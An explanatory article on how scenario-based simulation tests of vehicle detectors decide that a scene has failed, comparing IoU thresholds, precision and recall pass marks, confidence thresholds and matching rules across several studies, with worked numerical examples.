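# What counts as a detection failure in scenario-based testing of vehicle detectors

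## What does a scenario-based test of a vehicle detector check?

A vehicle detector is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image from a car's camera and marks the vehicles in it with rectangles called bounding boxes. In the common modular design of an automated car, the detector is part of the perception module. A prediction module then estimates where the detected vehicles will go, a planning module picks a path among them, and a control module steers and brakes. If the detector draws no box for a car, the later modules do not take that car into account.

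Scenario-based testing checks a vehicle detector on simulated scenes. Engineers have traditionally used hand-labelled photographs, but these are slow and expensive to collect, and some of the most important scenes, such as crashes, are rare and too dangerous to stage. In a simulated test, the tester places vehicles on a virtual road, renders the picture a camera would take, runs the detector on it and compares the detector's boxes with the vehicles' true positions. Often the tester also searches the possible scenes for one that breaks a stated requirement. Engineers call this search falsification and the scene it finds a counterexample. Before the search can start, someone has to write down the failure rule, which is the full condition under which a scene counts as failed, including thresholds and exclusions.

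### From a program to a pass or a fail

Testers can describe the scenes they want in a short program, using the language introduced in *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019). The shortest useful program has three lines: it loads a library with the simulator's roads and car models, creates the car that carries the camera, and creates one more car. If the program doesn't specify positions, each car is placed at a random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic. The tester can add one phrase to put the second car 20 to 40 metres ahead of the camera and up to 10 metres to either side. The program defines a distribution over scenes, and each run draws one scene from it.

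The software discards any draw in which two cars overlap or a car lies outside the permitted area or the camera car's field of view, and draws again. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in the extended version of *Scenic*, report that this took at most several hundred attempts, or a matter of seconds, for every reasonable program they tried. The field of view is a sector of a circle, so a car directly behind another passes the check even though it may be completely hidden from the camera.

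A simulator then renders the scene. Both versions of the study used the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with 13 car models, 14 kinds of weather and a variable time of day. They fed the images to SqueezeDet, a detector network designed for driving.

The simulator supplies the ground truth along with the picture. *Bounding boxes*, a tutorial for the driving simulator CARLA, shows how to extract it. A script projects the eight corners of a vehicle's three-dimensional box into the camera image, then uses the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest projected points to form a flat ground-truth box. It includes only vehicles that are less than 50 metres away and in front of the camera. It exports only boxes that lie wholly inside the picture, so a car that straddles the image edge is missing from the ground truth. The tutorial notes that it does not account for overlapping boxes.

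The detector receives the same picture and returns a list of boxes, each with a confidence score. The tester discards the boxes that score below a confidence threshold, pairs the rest with ground-truth boxes, and counts the unpaired boxes in both sets. The tester then applies the failure rule to these counts to decide whether the scene passes or fails.

### Misses, false positives and the scores built on them

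The usual measure for pairing predicted boxes with ground-truth boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a ground-truth box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Fremont and colleagues follow the common practice of accepting a predicted box when its IoU with the ground-truth box exceeds 0.5, so this one would count as a match.

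Suppose this box belongs to car A, the nearer of two cars in an image. Car B is farther away, partly hidden by A, and has a ground-truth box 60 pixels wide and 40 pixels high. The detector draws a box of the right size for B but 30 pixels to one side, which gives an IoU of one third. It also draws a box around a roadside container. The detector scores the boxes 0.95 for car A, 0.60 for car B and 0.35 for the container.

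The box on car A is a true positive, meaning it matches a ground-truth vehicle. Car B has no matching box, so it counts as a miss, or false negative. The box on the container is a false positive, a predicted box that matches no ground-truth vehicle. The box that the detector drew for B is also a false positive, because it fits too badly to match. A misplaced box like this usually leads to both a miss and a false positive.

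Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match, here 1 of 3. Recall is the share of vehicles that the detector found, here 1 of 2. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.40. The table gives scores for the same three boxes under slightly different rules.

| Rule | Matches | False positives | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
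| IoU above 0.5, every box kept | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| IoU above 0.5, scores below 0.4 discarded | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| IoU above 0.3, every box kept | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| IoU above 0.5, every box kept, car B and the box near it left out as too hidden | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The picture and the detector's output are the same in every row. A tester who fails every scene with a miss would pass this one if the IoU threshold dropped to 0.3 or if car B no longer counted. The rule must also define precision for when the detector returns no boxes, because the formula then gives zero divided by zero. F1 gives a miss and a false positive equal weight, though on the road a miss may cause a collision and a false positive may cause needless braking.

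The score a rule uses can matter as much as its threshold. Fremont and colleagues examined an image in which the detector drew three boxes for a single car seen from behind, giving a precision of 33.3% and a recall of 100%. They then varied the scene in nine ways (the car's model and colour, its position, the background and so on) and rendered 150 images of each variant. Average precision ranged from 50.5% to 80.3%, while recall never fell below 98.6%. A rule that checked only whether the detector had found the car would have passed almost all of these images and missed the fault, which the researchers went on to diagnose and reduce by retraining.

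Their comparison of weather conditions shows the same pattern. The network reached 85.7% precision and 94.3% recall on sunny noon scenes, but 72.8% precision and 92.8% recall on rainy midnight scenes, a drop of about 13 points in precision and 1.5 points in recall. These averages over whole test sets are suitable for comparing conditions, but falsification requires a verdict on each scene, and studies set the pass mark for it in quite different ways.

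### Why the failure rule is a choice

A simulator provides the exact position of every car, but this does not determine whether a detector should have found a car behind a building, a car 150 metres away, or a car with only its bumper in the image.

The CARLA simulator supplies bounding boxes even for vehicles hidden behind walls. *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* (Chaar, Raiyn and Weidl, 2025) calls these "ghost boxes" and removes them using a second simulated camera that colours each pixel by the type of object it shows. The filter keeps a car's box only if at least 10% of its area has the colour for cars, though users can change this threshold. Without such a filter, the test counts a miss when a detector fails to report a car that nobody could have seen. But at the 10% threshold, a detector isn't penalised for missing a car that fills only 8% of its box. The filter would also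 seem to keep the box of a car completely hidden behind another car, because all cars have the same colour and the front car's pixels fill the box.

Human labels in recorded data may also be incomplete. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of detectors that work from laser scans, lists among its threats to validity that boxes on unlabelled objects count as wrong. On KITTI, a public set of recorded drives, one of its acceptance thresholds let through 1,536 detections counted as wrong that lay inside the camera image, overlapped no labelled object of another class, and had little or no overlap with any labelled car. The paper does not establish how many of them are on real vehicles. A simulator avoids this problem because its list of cars is complete, but the tester still has to decide which cars on the list count.

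Software testers call the mechanism that separates passes from failures a test oracle. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) sets out the decisions involved in defining a test oracle for a driving system's perception. The table lists the main decisions and how, according to Hoss, the tracking benchmark of nuScenes, a public set of recorded city drives, handles each.

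| Choice | What the tester decides | nuScenes tracking benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered | Whether the reference data cover the same region as the system under test | Reference sensors cover at least the tested system's whole region |
| Occlusion | Whether the system must find vehicles hidden from it | Still tests camera-only systems on objects that only the laser scanner may reach |
| Labelling | Which objects get a label, and where the box ends | Human annotators follow written instructions; an object needs at least one laser or radar point |
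| Relevant areas | Which places and objects do not count | Nothing beyond 40 to 50 m, depending on the class; no bicycles in racks |
| Matching distance | How to measure fit, and how much error to allow | Distance between centres on the ground, up to 2 m, same class only |
| Matching algorithm | Whether several boxes may match one object | One to one, with an algorithm that minimises the total distance |
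| Timing | Whether a single missed frame counts, and whether slow computation does | Every missed frame counts; computing time does not |
| Confidence | Which scores are high enough | Averages over 40 thresholds |

Several of these choices act together when a system detects only the rear end of a truck, an example Hoss illustrates. The centre of the predicted box is then far from the centre of the truck, and the overlap is small, so the usual limits of 2 metres or an IoU of 0.5 could both rule out a match. The truck would then count as one miss and one false positive, even though the system correctly located the rear end, which is the part that matters to a car driving behind it. A looser limit would accept the match, but it might also pair unrelated boxes.

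Testers often leave such choices unstated. When Hoss applied the checklist to an earlier test of his own, he marked five entries as never published, including that he had analysed objects only while nothing blocked the line of sight and that he had set no confidence threshold. He considers such omissions tolerable when a test only gives feedback to developers, but not when it supports a case for releasing a vehicle onto public roads. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers, 59% of them at research institutes, and report a lack of comprehensive testing criteria among the main gaps.

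Even a fully documented rule doesn't establish how detection errors relate to safety. Hoss points out that a true positive can be unsafe if the system badly misjudges the detected vehicle's speed, and that a miss or a false positive can be safe if it is far enough away. According to Hoss, researchers are still working out how to design an oracle that identifies exactly those perception errors that make the vehicle fail.

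### Wrong boxes and broken driving requirements

A detector-level failure occurs when the boxes on an image break one of the rules described so far. A system-level failure occurs when the vehicle hits another car or breaks some other driving requirement. The two usually come from different kinds of test. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, distinguish offline testing, which runs a network by itself on a dataset prepared independently of it, from online testing, which embeds the network in a closed loop. There, the network's output drives the vehicle, and the vehicle's motion changes the network's next input.

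Fremont and colleagues ran a closed-loop test alongside their detector experiments. A simulated car turned right at a junction while a crossing car ran a red light, and the two had to stay more than 5 metres apart at all times. Across 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, about 21% and 17% of runs broke this requirement. The requirement doesn't involve bounding boxes, and the driving agent had no perception component, so a detector could not have caused any of these violations. *ScenicRules* (2026) takes the same approach with a longer list of requirements, including rules on collisions, clearance ahead and time to collision. In one scenario program, the tested car goes straight through a junction as an oncoming car turns left, and two runs of that program can break different rules.

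The software between the detector and the brakes can absorb some errors. In the stopped-car case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker keeps tracking a detected car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks both perception and the whole system in the same run. It scores perception by IoU, with more weight on nearer objects, and records a system failure when the distance between the tested car and another object reaches zero. A run counts as a failure caused by perception only if a collision occurs and, shortly before it, the perception module was in error while the other modules worked correctly. Under this scheme, missing a distant vehicle that has no bearing on the tested car's path is a perception error but need not lead to a system failure.

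## How do studies decide that a scene has failed?

A search for failing scenes needs a pass mark that works on one picture at a time. Two studies of vehicle detectors give exact thresholds. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) pasted one, two or three cars onto road backgrounds and varied the cars' positions and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. They call a picture misclassified if the detector's precision or recall on it is less than 0.75 (the 0.75 rule). In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) rendered scenes from Scenic programs in Grand Theft Auto V. They label a picture correct only if the detector's F1 score on it exceeds 0.8 (the F1 rule).

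Both groups count a box as a match when its IoU with a ground-truth box exceeds 0.5. Fremont and colleagues use the same threshold, but their detector experiments measure only precision and recall averaged over sets of images, with no pass mark for a single image. All three groups tested SqueezeDet, a 2016 network whose error rates are weak evidence of how detectors perform in 2026. The failure rules, however, work with any detector that returns boxes.

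### How the number of cars changes the verdict

Both pass marks are equivalent to conditions on the numbers of matches (M), false positives (F) and misses (N). Precision, M / (M + F), is at least 0.75 exactly when M ≥ 3F. Recall, M / (M + N), is at least 0.75 exactly when M ≥ 3N. The F1 score, 2M / (2M + F + N), exceeds 0.8 exactly when M > 2(F + N).

A picture therefore passes the 0.75 rule if it has at least three matches for every false positive and at least three for every miss. It passes the F1 rule if it has more than twice as many matches as false positives and misses combined. The table shows the effect of a single error. The first number in brackets is the lower of precision and recall, and the second is F1.

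| Cars in the picture | One car missed | One extra box | One misplaced box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails both (0, 0) | Fails both (0.50, 0.67) | Fails both (0, 0) |
| 2 | Fails both (0.50, 0.67) | Fails both (0.67, 0.80) | Fails both (0.50, 0.50) |
| 3 | Fails both (0.67, 0.80) | Passes both (0.75, 0.86) | Fails both (0.67, 0.67) |
| 4 | Passes both (0.75, 0.86) | Passes both (0.80, 0.89) | Passes 0.75 rule, fails F1 rule (0.75, 0.75) |
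| 5 | Passes both (0.80, 0.89) | Passes both (0.83, 0.91) | Passes 0.75 rule, fails F1 rule (0.80, 0.80) |
| 6 | Passes both (0.83, 0.91) | Passes both (0.86, 0.92) | Passes both (0.83, 0.83) |

Several of these verdicts depend on a score that exactly equals the threshold. If the detector misses one of three cars, F1 is exactly 0.80, and the picture fails because the score has to exceed 0.8. If it misses one of four, recall is exactly 0.75, and the picture passes because only a lower score fails. A tester who copied either threshold but confused "more than" with "at least" would reverse the verdict on a common kind of scene.

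For pictures with up to three cars, the two rules agree on every possible combination of errors, provided that both treat duplicate boxes alike. To pass either rule, the detector must find every car and draw no extra boxes, except that one extra box is allowed when there are three cars. Dreossi and colleagues never put more than three cars in a picture, so if duplicates were treated alike, the F1 rule would have given them the same counterexamples.

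They also added counterexamples to the training set, retrained the detector and searched again. The first search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. They describe this growing difficulty as an informal measure of increasing assurance in the model. However, the measure depends on the rule for what counts as a counterexample. A detector that found all the cars but drew one extra box in every three-car picture would never produce a three-car counterexample.

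With four cars, the two rules give different results only when the detector misses one car and draws one false positive. A single misplaced box usually causes both errors. In heavier traffic, the F1 rule is sometimes more lenient. If the detector finds all of five cars but draws two extra boxes, precision is 0.71 and F1 is 0.83, so the picture fails the 0.75 rule and passes the F1 rule. The same happens if it misses three cars out of ten and draws no extra boxes, which gives a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.82.

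Neither rule depends on which car the detector missed. One scenario that Kim and colleagues wrote has four cars in view. The nearest, 8 or 9 metres ahead, is cutting into the camera car's lane, and an oncoming car is straying over the centre line. The researchers say that missing these two cars may be safety-critical. If the detector misses both, F1 is 0.67 and the picture fails, but if it misses only the car that is cutting in, F1 is 0.86 and the picture counts as correct.

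The number of cars also affects comparisons between scenarios. Kim and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 10,000 images from the game. For each of four scenarios, they then generated 950 images to learn when the detector fails and another 950 to test what they had learned. The table lists each scenario's failure rate and the smallest error that makes an image in that scenario count as a failure.

| Scenario | Cars | Pictures that fail | Smallest error that fails a picture |
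|---|---|---|---|
| A car juts out over a striped traffic island | 1 | 34.7% | One miss or one extra box |
| One car hides part of another at a T-junction | 2 | 27.7% | One miss or one extra box |
| Three cars merge against the glare of a low sun | 3 | 38.3% | One miss or two extra boxes |
| One car cuts in and another crosses the centre line | 4 | 10.4% | Any two errors |

The four-car scenario has by far the lowest failure rate, at 10.4%, but it's also the only one in which a picture can pass even if the detector misses a car. The researchers don't report how many of its pictures contained exactly one error, so the lower rate doesn't show that the detector performed better on this scenario than on the others.

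### Duplicates and other extra boxes

Studies differ on whether a second well-fitting box on the same car is a false positive. Kim and colleagues count duplicate predictions on one ground-truth box as false positives. Dreossi and colleagues and Fremont and colleagues both define a false positive as a predicted box that does not match any ground-truth box. Taken literally, this definition excludes duplicates, because a duplicate with an IoU above 0.5 does match a ground-truth box. A detector that predicted three such boxes on one car and no other boxes would then have 100% precision.

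In the Scenic study, the detector reported a single car as three. Its precision was 33.3% with full recall, which means one match and two false positives. This suggests a stricter count, in which the researchers' program allowed each car only one match. But the literal wording gives the same result if the two extra boxes fitted the car too poorly to reach an IoU of 0.5, and the published definition is compatible with both explanations.

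Studies usually remove the ambiguity with one-to-one matching, in which each ground-truth box is matched to at most one predicted box and vice versa. This makes every duplicate a false positive, and it also changes which cars count as found. Suppose one car stands partly behind another, and their ground-truth boxes are the same height, 100 pixels wide and offset horizontally by 40 pixels. A predicted box of the same size, halfway between them, has an IoU of 80/120 = 0.67 with each. That box would count as finding both cars if it could be matched twice. With one-to-one matching, one of the cars is a miss, so recall is 0.5 and the picture fails under either rule.

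The order in which a program pairs the boxes can matter too. Take the same two cars, with car A's box on the left and car B's on the right, and let the detector draw two boxes:

- Box 1 lies 18 pixels to the right of A's true box. Its IoU is 0.69 with A and 0.64 with B.
- Box 2 lies 20 pixels to the left of A's true box. Its IoU is 0.67 with A and 0.25 with B.

Suppose box 1 fits cars A and B, box 2 fits only A, and the best fit is between box 1 and A. A program that pairs the best-fitting boxes first gives box 1 to A. Box 2 then has no car left that it fits, so the program counts one match, one false positive and one miss. A program that looks for the largest number of matches gives box 1 to B and box 2 to A, and counts no errors. None of the three SqueezeDet studies includes a matching procedure in its definitions. The choice of procedure matters most when cars overlap in the image, a situation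 testers like to generate on purpose.

Some false positives came from pedestrians that were not in the Scenic program. Grand Theft Auto V sometimes placed them close to the camera, and the detector often mistook them for cars. The game gave Kim and colleagues no way to remove them or record their positions. In the two-car scenario, one such false positive lowers F1 to exactly 0.80, so the image fails even though the detector found both cars. In the three-car scenario, the same error would not change the verdict.

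The pedestrians may also have affected the analysis of those failures. The researchers learned the conditions for failure from recorded features of each scene, such as weather, time and car model, but pedestrians were not among them. They conjecture that this is why one of their two learning methods, which best described failures in the other scenarios, did not do so in the two-car one.

Backgrounds can also cause false positives. The three backgrounds that recurred most often among Dreossi and colleagues' counterexamples were a narrow bridge in a forest, an indoor car park and a city centre. They attribute this to dense detail that leads to false positives.

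A detector can also draw a box in the right place but give it the wrong label. *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a comparison of two detectors on street scenes, reports that one detector labelled a car as a truck. If a tester counts a match only when the classes agree, that mistake counts as one miss and one false positive, even though the detector located the vehicle.

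### The confidence threshold

Raising the confidence threshold removes false positives but causes misses. *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* compares thresholds of 80% and 50% on the same images. In a scene with more than ten vehicles and eight pedestrians, the detector YOLOv5 found only the vehicles at 80%, but found both the vehicles and the pedestrians at 50%.

The effect on a pass or fail verdict is not always in the same direction. Suppose a picture contains three cars and the detector boxes all of them, with scores of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.45. It also draws a duplicate box on the first car, with a score of 0.55, and a box on a billboard, with a score of 0.35. If duplicates count as false positives, the verdicts are as follows.

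| Boxes kept | Matches | False positives | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 | Verdict under both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.3 or more | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | Fails |
| Score of 0.4 or more | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | Passes |
| Score of 0.5 or more | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Fails |
| Score of 0.6 or more | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | Fails |

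The picture passes only if the confidence threshold is above 0.35 and no higher than 0.45. With a lower threshold it fails because of surplus boxes, and with a higher one because of a missed car. Neither the 0.75 rule nor the F1 rule has a stated confidence threshold, so anyone repeating the searches has to find it elsewhere, for instance in the code that Dreossi and colleagues released.

### Which kind of error made the picture fail?

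A rule that combines precision and recall does not distinguish a missed car from a car with two boxes on it, which limits what the studies can conclude from their counterexamples.

Kim and colleagues, for example, got their main result by first using two standard methods to learn which conditions go with failure. Decision trees split the scenes on one feature at a time, and the anchors method looks for a few conditions that together nearly guarantee a given label. Kim and colleagues then wrote the learned conditions back into the Scenic program, generated 500 new images and counted the failures again.

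In the one-car scenario, the conditions that best predicted failure were that the car was within 8.84 metres, was of one particular model and stood in one part of the scene. The detector failed on 87.2% of pictures that met these conditions, compared with 34.7% overall. The condition that best predicted success amounted to a distance of more than 11 metres. The detector was correct on 89.4% of those pictures, compared with 65.3% overall. The researchers call it counter-intuitive that the detector fails on close cars and does well on more distant ones.

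The 8.84-metre limit applies only in that scenario and only together with the other two conditions. In the two-car scenario, the learned limit was 11.3 metres, combined with conditions on the hour and the weather, and the failure rate rose only from 27.7% to 44.9%. The best failure conditions for the three-car and four-car scenarios don't include distance. One set combines car colours with the weather, the hour and a car's heading, and the other consists of car models.

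Kim and colleagues do not say what kind of error the detector made on the close cars. When a picture contains one car, F1 exceeds 0.8 only if the detector draws exactly one box and that box fits the car. The picture therefore fails if the detector misses the car, misplaces the box, draws a duplicate or draws a box on a passer-by.

The Scenic experiments offer a clue, because Fremont and colleagues used the same network and game and also found that the detector did worse when cars were closer to the camera. They tested nine variants of a scene in which the detector had reported one car as three. Every image in these variants contains one car, so average recall is the share of images in which the detector found it. Based on the published recalls, it missed the car in 4 of 1,350 images.

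Average precision was far lower, at 53.1% when the car stayed close but its position varied, and 67.5% when it could be at any position and angle. The trouble with close cars in that experiment was therefore almost always extra boxes. The same may be true of the failures within 8.84 metres, but the two groups trained SqueezeDet on different images, and nobody has published how many of those failures were misses and how many were extra boxes. The difference matters to a driver because the planning module still receives a detection of the car when there is a duplicate box, but a miss can leave it unaware of a car less than nine metres ahead.

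Dreossi and colleagues draw a conclusion that their rule doesn't support. They listed the features of 500 counterexamples in an "error table" and looked for recurring combinations. A forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera appeared 13 times. From this they conclude that the model "does not detect white cars driving away from us in forest roads". But a picture enters the table if either score is below 0.75, so the detector may have found the white car in some or all of the 13 pictures and also drawn extra boxes. They would need to count misses separately to tell.

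The error table still helped find more failures. When the researchers restricted the search to the features the table pointed to, 10,000 attempts produced 329 counterexamples, against 103 for uniform random sampling. These counterexamples were pictures that broke the 0.75 rule, whatever the error in them.

### Averages over sets of images

Fremont and colleagues calculate precision and recall for each image, then average them over the set. Dreossi and colleagues do the same but also give each image a pass-or-fail verdict, so their study shows how far the averages and the verdicts can diverge.

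On 750 random pictures, their original detector had an average precision and an average recall of about 98%. They then gathered counterexamples with several sampling methods and kept half of each collection as a test set. The original detector had failed on every picture in these sets, but one low score is enough for a failure, even if the other score is 100%. This is why, on the set whose pictures had to differ from each other by a minimum amount, average recall was 83.7%, above the pass mark of 75%, while average precision was 74.3%.

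Working back from an average to a number of failures is equally hard. The lowest average precision among the nine Scenic variants was 50.5%, when the background changed. In a picture with one car, one extra box gives a precision of 0.5 and two give 0.33. An average of 50.5% could therefore come from one extra box in about 99% of the images or two extra boxes in about 74% of them, and every one of those images would fail both per-image rules.

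Averages can also lead to different conclusions about which scenes are hard for a detector. In two experiments, Fremont and colleagues tested SqueezeDet on images in which one car partly hides another. They had trained it in one experiment on images captured while the game's software drove around at random, and in the other on images of two cars placed by a general Scenic program.

| Training images | Test images | Average precision | Average recall |
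|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 from random driving | Random driving | 72.9% | 37.1% |
| 5,000 from random driving | Overlapping cars | 62.8% | 65.7% |
| 1,000 of two cars | Two cars | 96.5% | 95.7% |
| 1,000 of two cars | Overlapping cars | 94.6% | 82.1% |

In the first experiment, precision was about 10 points lower on images with overlapping cars than on random-driving images, and the researchers concluded that the network was drawing poorer boxes. Recall was much higher on the overlapping cars. They presume this is because those images always contain exactly two cars, while the random-driving images can contain many. In the second experiment, both test sets had the same number of cars. With overlap, precision hardly changed, but recall fell by almost 14 points. This comparison is better controlled, and it suggests that the detector's main problem with overlap is missing a car.

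A third measure is AP, which also stands for average precision but is the area under a precision-recall curve, not a mean over images. To compute it, a tester ranks the detector's boxes by confidence and calculates precision and recall at each possible threshold. AP therefore doesn't depend on one chosen confidence threshold, but it doesn't determine whether the detector failed on any single scene. For the detector trained on random driving, AP was 36.1% on random-driving images and 61.7% on overlapping cars, so overlap looks easy by this measure.

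The choice of score also affects the choice of remedy. After investigating why the detector reported one car as three, Fremont and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training images with pictures of close cars. Precision on the general test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, and recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%.

Dreossi and colleagues compared detectors that they had retrained on counterexamples from different sampling methods. On a mixed set of counterexamples, the detector retrained using cross-entropy sampling, which uses earlier samples to guide later ones, had 78.4% precision and 78.7% recall. The one retrained using uniform random sampling had 77.0% and 88.2%. A developer would slightly prefer the first detector if the main concern were needless braking, but strongly prefer the second if it were missed cars.

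*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly criticizes mAP, the mean of AP over object classes, for revealing little about where a detector fails. It cites TIDE, a method that splits detection errors into six types and measures how much each type lowers mAP. The paper itself analyzes individual detection outcomes, looking for objects on which a camera-based and a laser-based detector disagree.

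### Rules in studies of newer detectors

Several newer studies define failure by the kind of error instead of setting a pass mark on precision and recall. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MultiTest*, inserted artificial cars and other objects into recorded camera images and laser scans, and tested five perception systems on the result. Three of the five combine camera and laser data. The study distinguishes three errors:

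- an object is missing if no predicted box overlaps its ground-truth box at all;
- a predicted box is a false detection if it overlaps no ground-truth box at all;
- a localisation failure is a box with some overlap, but an IoU of no more than 0.5.

The formulas separate a missed car from a badly drawn box, two errors that the SqueezeDet rules mix together. But the formulas have no error class for duplicates, because a second well-fitting box on a car counts as a successful detection.

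Overlapping cars in a flat image cause another difficulty. If the detector finds the front car and misses the one behind, the front car's box may still overlap the hidden car's ground-truth box. The hidden car then doesn't meet the formula for a missing car. The front car's box doesn't count as a localisation failure either, because that class excludes boxes that are already successful detections. Under a literal reading of the definitions, the missed car is therefore not an error. Three-dimensional boxes avoid this, since two cars can't occupy the same space.

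*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a stricter and simpler rule, but for detecting people rather than vehicles. It labels a photograph safe only if the detector YOLOv8 finds every person in it, with IoU and confidence thresholds of 0.5. It uses these labels to train and test a monitor that predicts when the detector will fail.

Under this rule, a detector is more likely to fail on a crowded picture. If it finds each person with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it finds everyone in 81% of pictures with four people and 60% of pictures with ten. The photographs in the study's validation set contain four people on average. The 0.75 rule and the F1 rule instead allow more errors as the detector finds more cars.

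The next table applies four rules to the same situations, treating the rule for people as if it covered cars.

| What the detector does | 0.75 rule | F1 rule | Every object found (*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*) | Error class (Gao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the nearest of four cars, with no box near it | Passes | Passes | Fails | Missing object |
| Draws three well-fitting boxes on a single car | Fails only if matching is one-to-one | Fails | Passes | None |
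| Misplaces one box among four cars, with an IoU of one third | Passes | Fails | Fails | Localisation failure |
| Finds both of two cars and boxes a pedestrian as a third | Fails | Fails | Passes | False detection |

No two of the rules agree on all four situations.

Some studies count wrong detections but not missed cars. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, the laser-scan study, classifies each detection as right or wrong. It builds its detections from the output of four networks, starting each one from a box drawn by the first network. If that network misses a car, no detection forms, even when the other three have found it, and the miss is not counted as a wrong detection.

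*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) tests YOLOv8 on road scenes that an image generator produces from scratch. The method generates a scene, records what the detector reports, and then adjusts the generator step by step until the detector's output changes. A second objective keeps the picture close to the original. For driving scenes, the paper measures success as the share of the five most confident detections whose most likely class has changed.

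The formula doesn't include box positions, so a car's box can slide half a length to one side without counting as a failure if its label stays the same. The formula also ignores changes to detections outside the five most confident. The researchers set this limit because a detector can return thousands of candidate boxes, and a single score averaged over all of them would give the search too little guidance.

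This measure compares the detector's output on the second picture with its output on the first, so it needs no ground-truth boxes and works on generated images that nobody has labeled. But if the detector mislabels an object in the first picture and labels it correctly in the second, the correction counts as a failure.

*CriticalScenes* (2026) treats a missed detection as a sign of poor rendering. Its software reconstructs recorded drives and changes one vehicle's path to create a dangerous encounter for training driving planners. To check that the altered vehicle still looks like a vehicle, the study measures how often a detector finds it in unobstructed views, accepting a detection whose centre lies within 2 metres of the true centre. The measure ignores false positives and other road users. A low score suggests that the scene is unsuitable for training, whereas a study that searches for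 detector failures could record the same misses as counterexamples.

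## How far off may a box be and still count as a detection?

The three SqueezeDet studies accept a predicted box when its IoU with the ground-truth box exceeds 0.5, and *CriticalScenes* accepts a detection whose centre lies within 2 metres of the true centre. Both criteria therefore count some inaccurate boxes as detections.

### The error that an IoU threshold allows

Suppose a predicted box has the right size but lies a distance d too far along a side of length L. The two boxes share a strip of length L − d and together cover a strip of length L + d. Their other side has the same length in both areas and cancels out, so

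IoU = (L − d) / (L + d).

The largest shift that still reaches a threshold t is therefore L × (1 − t) / (1 + t), which is a third of the side at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.18 of the side at 0.7.

Suppose the box has the right centre and proportions but the wrong size, with each side s times its true length. If s is below 1, the predicted box lies inside the true one and the IoU is s². If s is above 1, the IoU is 1/s². The table gives the largest error of each kind, as a share of the true side, that still keeps the IoU at or above a given threshold.

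| Error | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.7 | IoU 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift along one side | 54% | 33% | 18% | 5% |
| Same relative shift along both sides | 32% | 18% | 9% | 3% |
| Both sides too short | 45% | 29% | 16% | 5% |
| Both sides too long | 83% | 41% | 20% | 5% |

Because the overlap threshold is a share of the total area the two boxes cover, the tolerance in pixels depends on how large the car looks. At a threshold of 0.7, a correctly sized box 300 pixels wide can be 53 pixels too far to one side and still count, but a box 30 pixels wide can be only 5 pixels off.

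### What the error means in metres

The planning module uses positions on the road, so pixel errors matter because they cause errors in the estimated distances. One simple method for a single camera is to estimate distance from apparent size. A car twice as far away looks half as tall, so a box with sides s times the right length gives a distance 1/s times the true one.

| True distance | Box too small, IoU 0.5 | Box too small, IoU 0.7 | Box too large, IoU 0.7 | Box too large, IoU 0.5 |
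|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 14.1 m | 12.0 m | 8.4 m | 7.1 m |
| 20 m | 28.3 m | 23.9 m | 16.7 m | 14.1 m |
| 40 m | 56.6 m | 47.8 m | 33.5 m | 28.3 m |

A test with a threshold of 0.5 can thus count a car at 20 metres as found when its box puts it at 28 metres. A vehicle approaching a stopped car at 50 km/h covers those 8 metres in 0.6 seconds. A box that is too large but has the same IoU gets the same score, though it puts the car at 14 metres. That error is the cautious one, because the vehicle may brake too early or for no reason, but it won't overestimate the distance to the car.

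These figures apply only if the box keeps its proportions. If only the height is wrong, the IoU equals the ratio of the heights, so a box with the right width and half the right height has an IoU of exactly 0.5. Software that estimates distance from height alone would place that car at 40 metres.

Other software estimates a car's distance from where it touches the road. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and the car ahead is 1.5 metres tall. The top of the car is then level with the horizon, and the bottom of its box is one box height below. If the detector draws the box a third of its height too high, the IoU is 0.5 and the bottom edge is only two thirds as far below the horizon as it should be, so a car 20 metres away appears to be 30 metres away. With a smaller upward shift that gives an IoU of 0.7, the same car appears to be about 24 metres away.

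These are all worst cases at the edge of the tolerance. Many vehicles also carry radar or a laser scanner, and a tracker can average out errors that vary from frame to frame, though not those of a detector that consistently draws boxes too small.

### Flat boxes, top-view boxes and three-dimensional boxes

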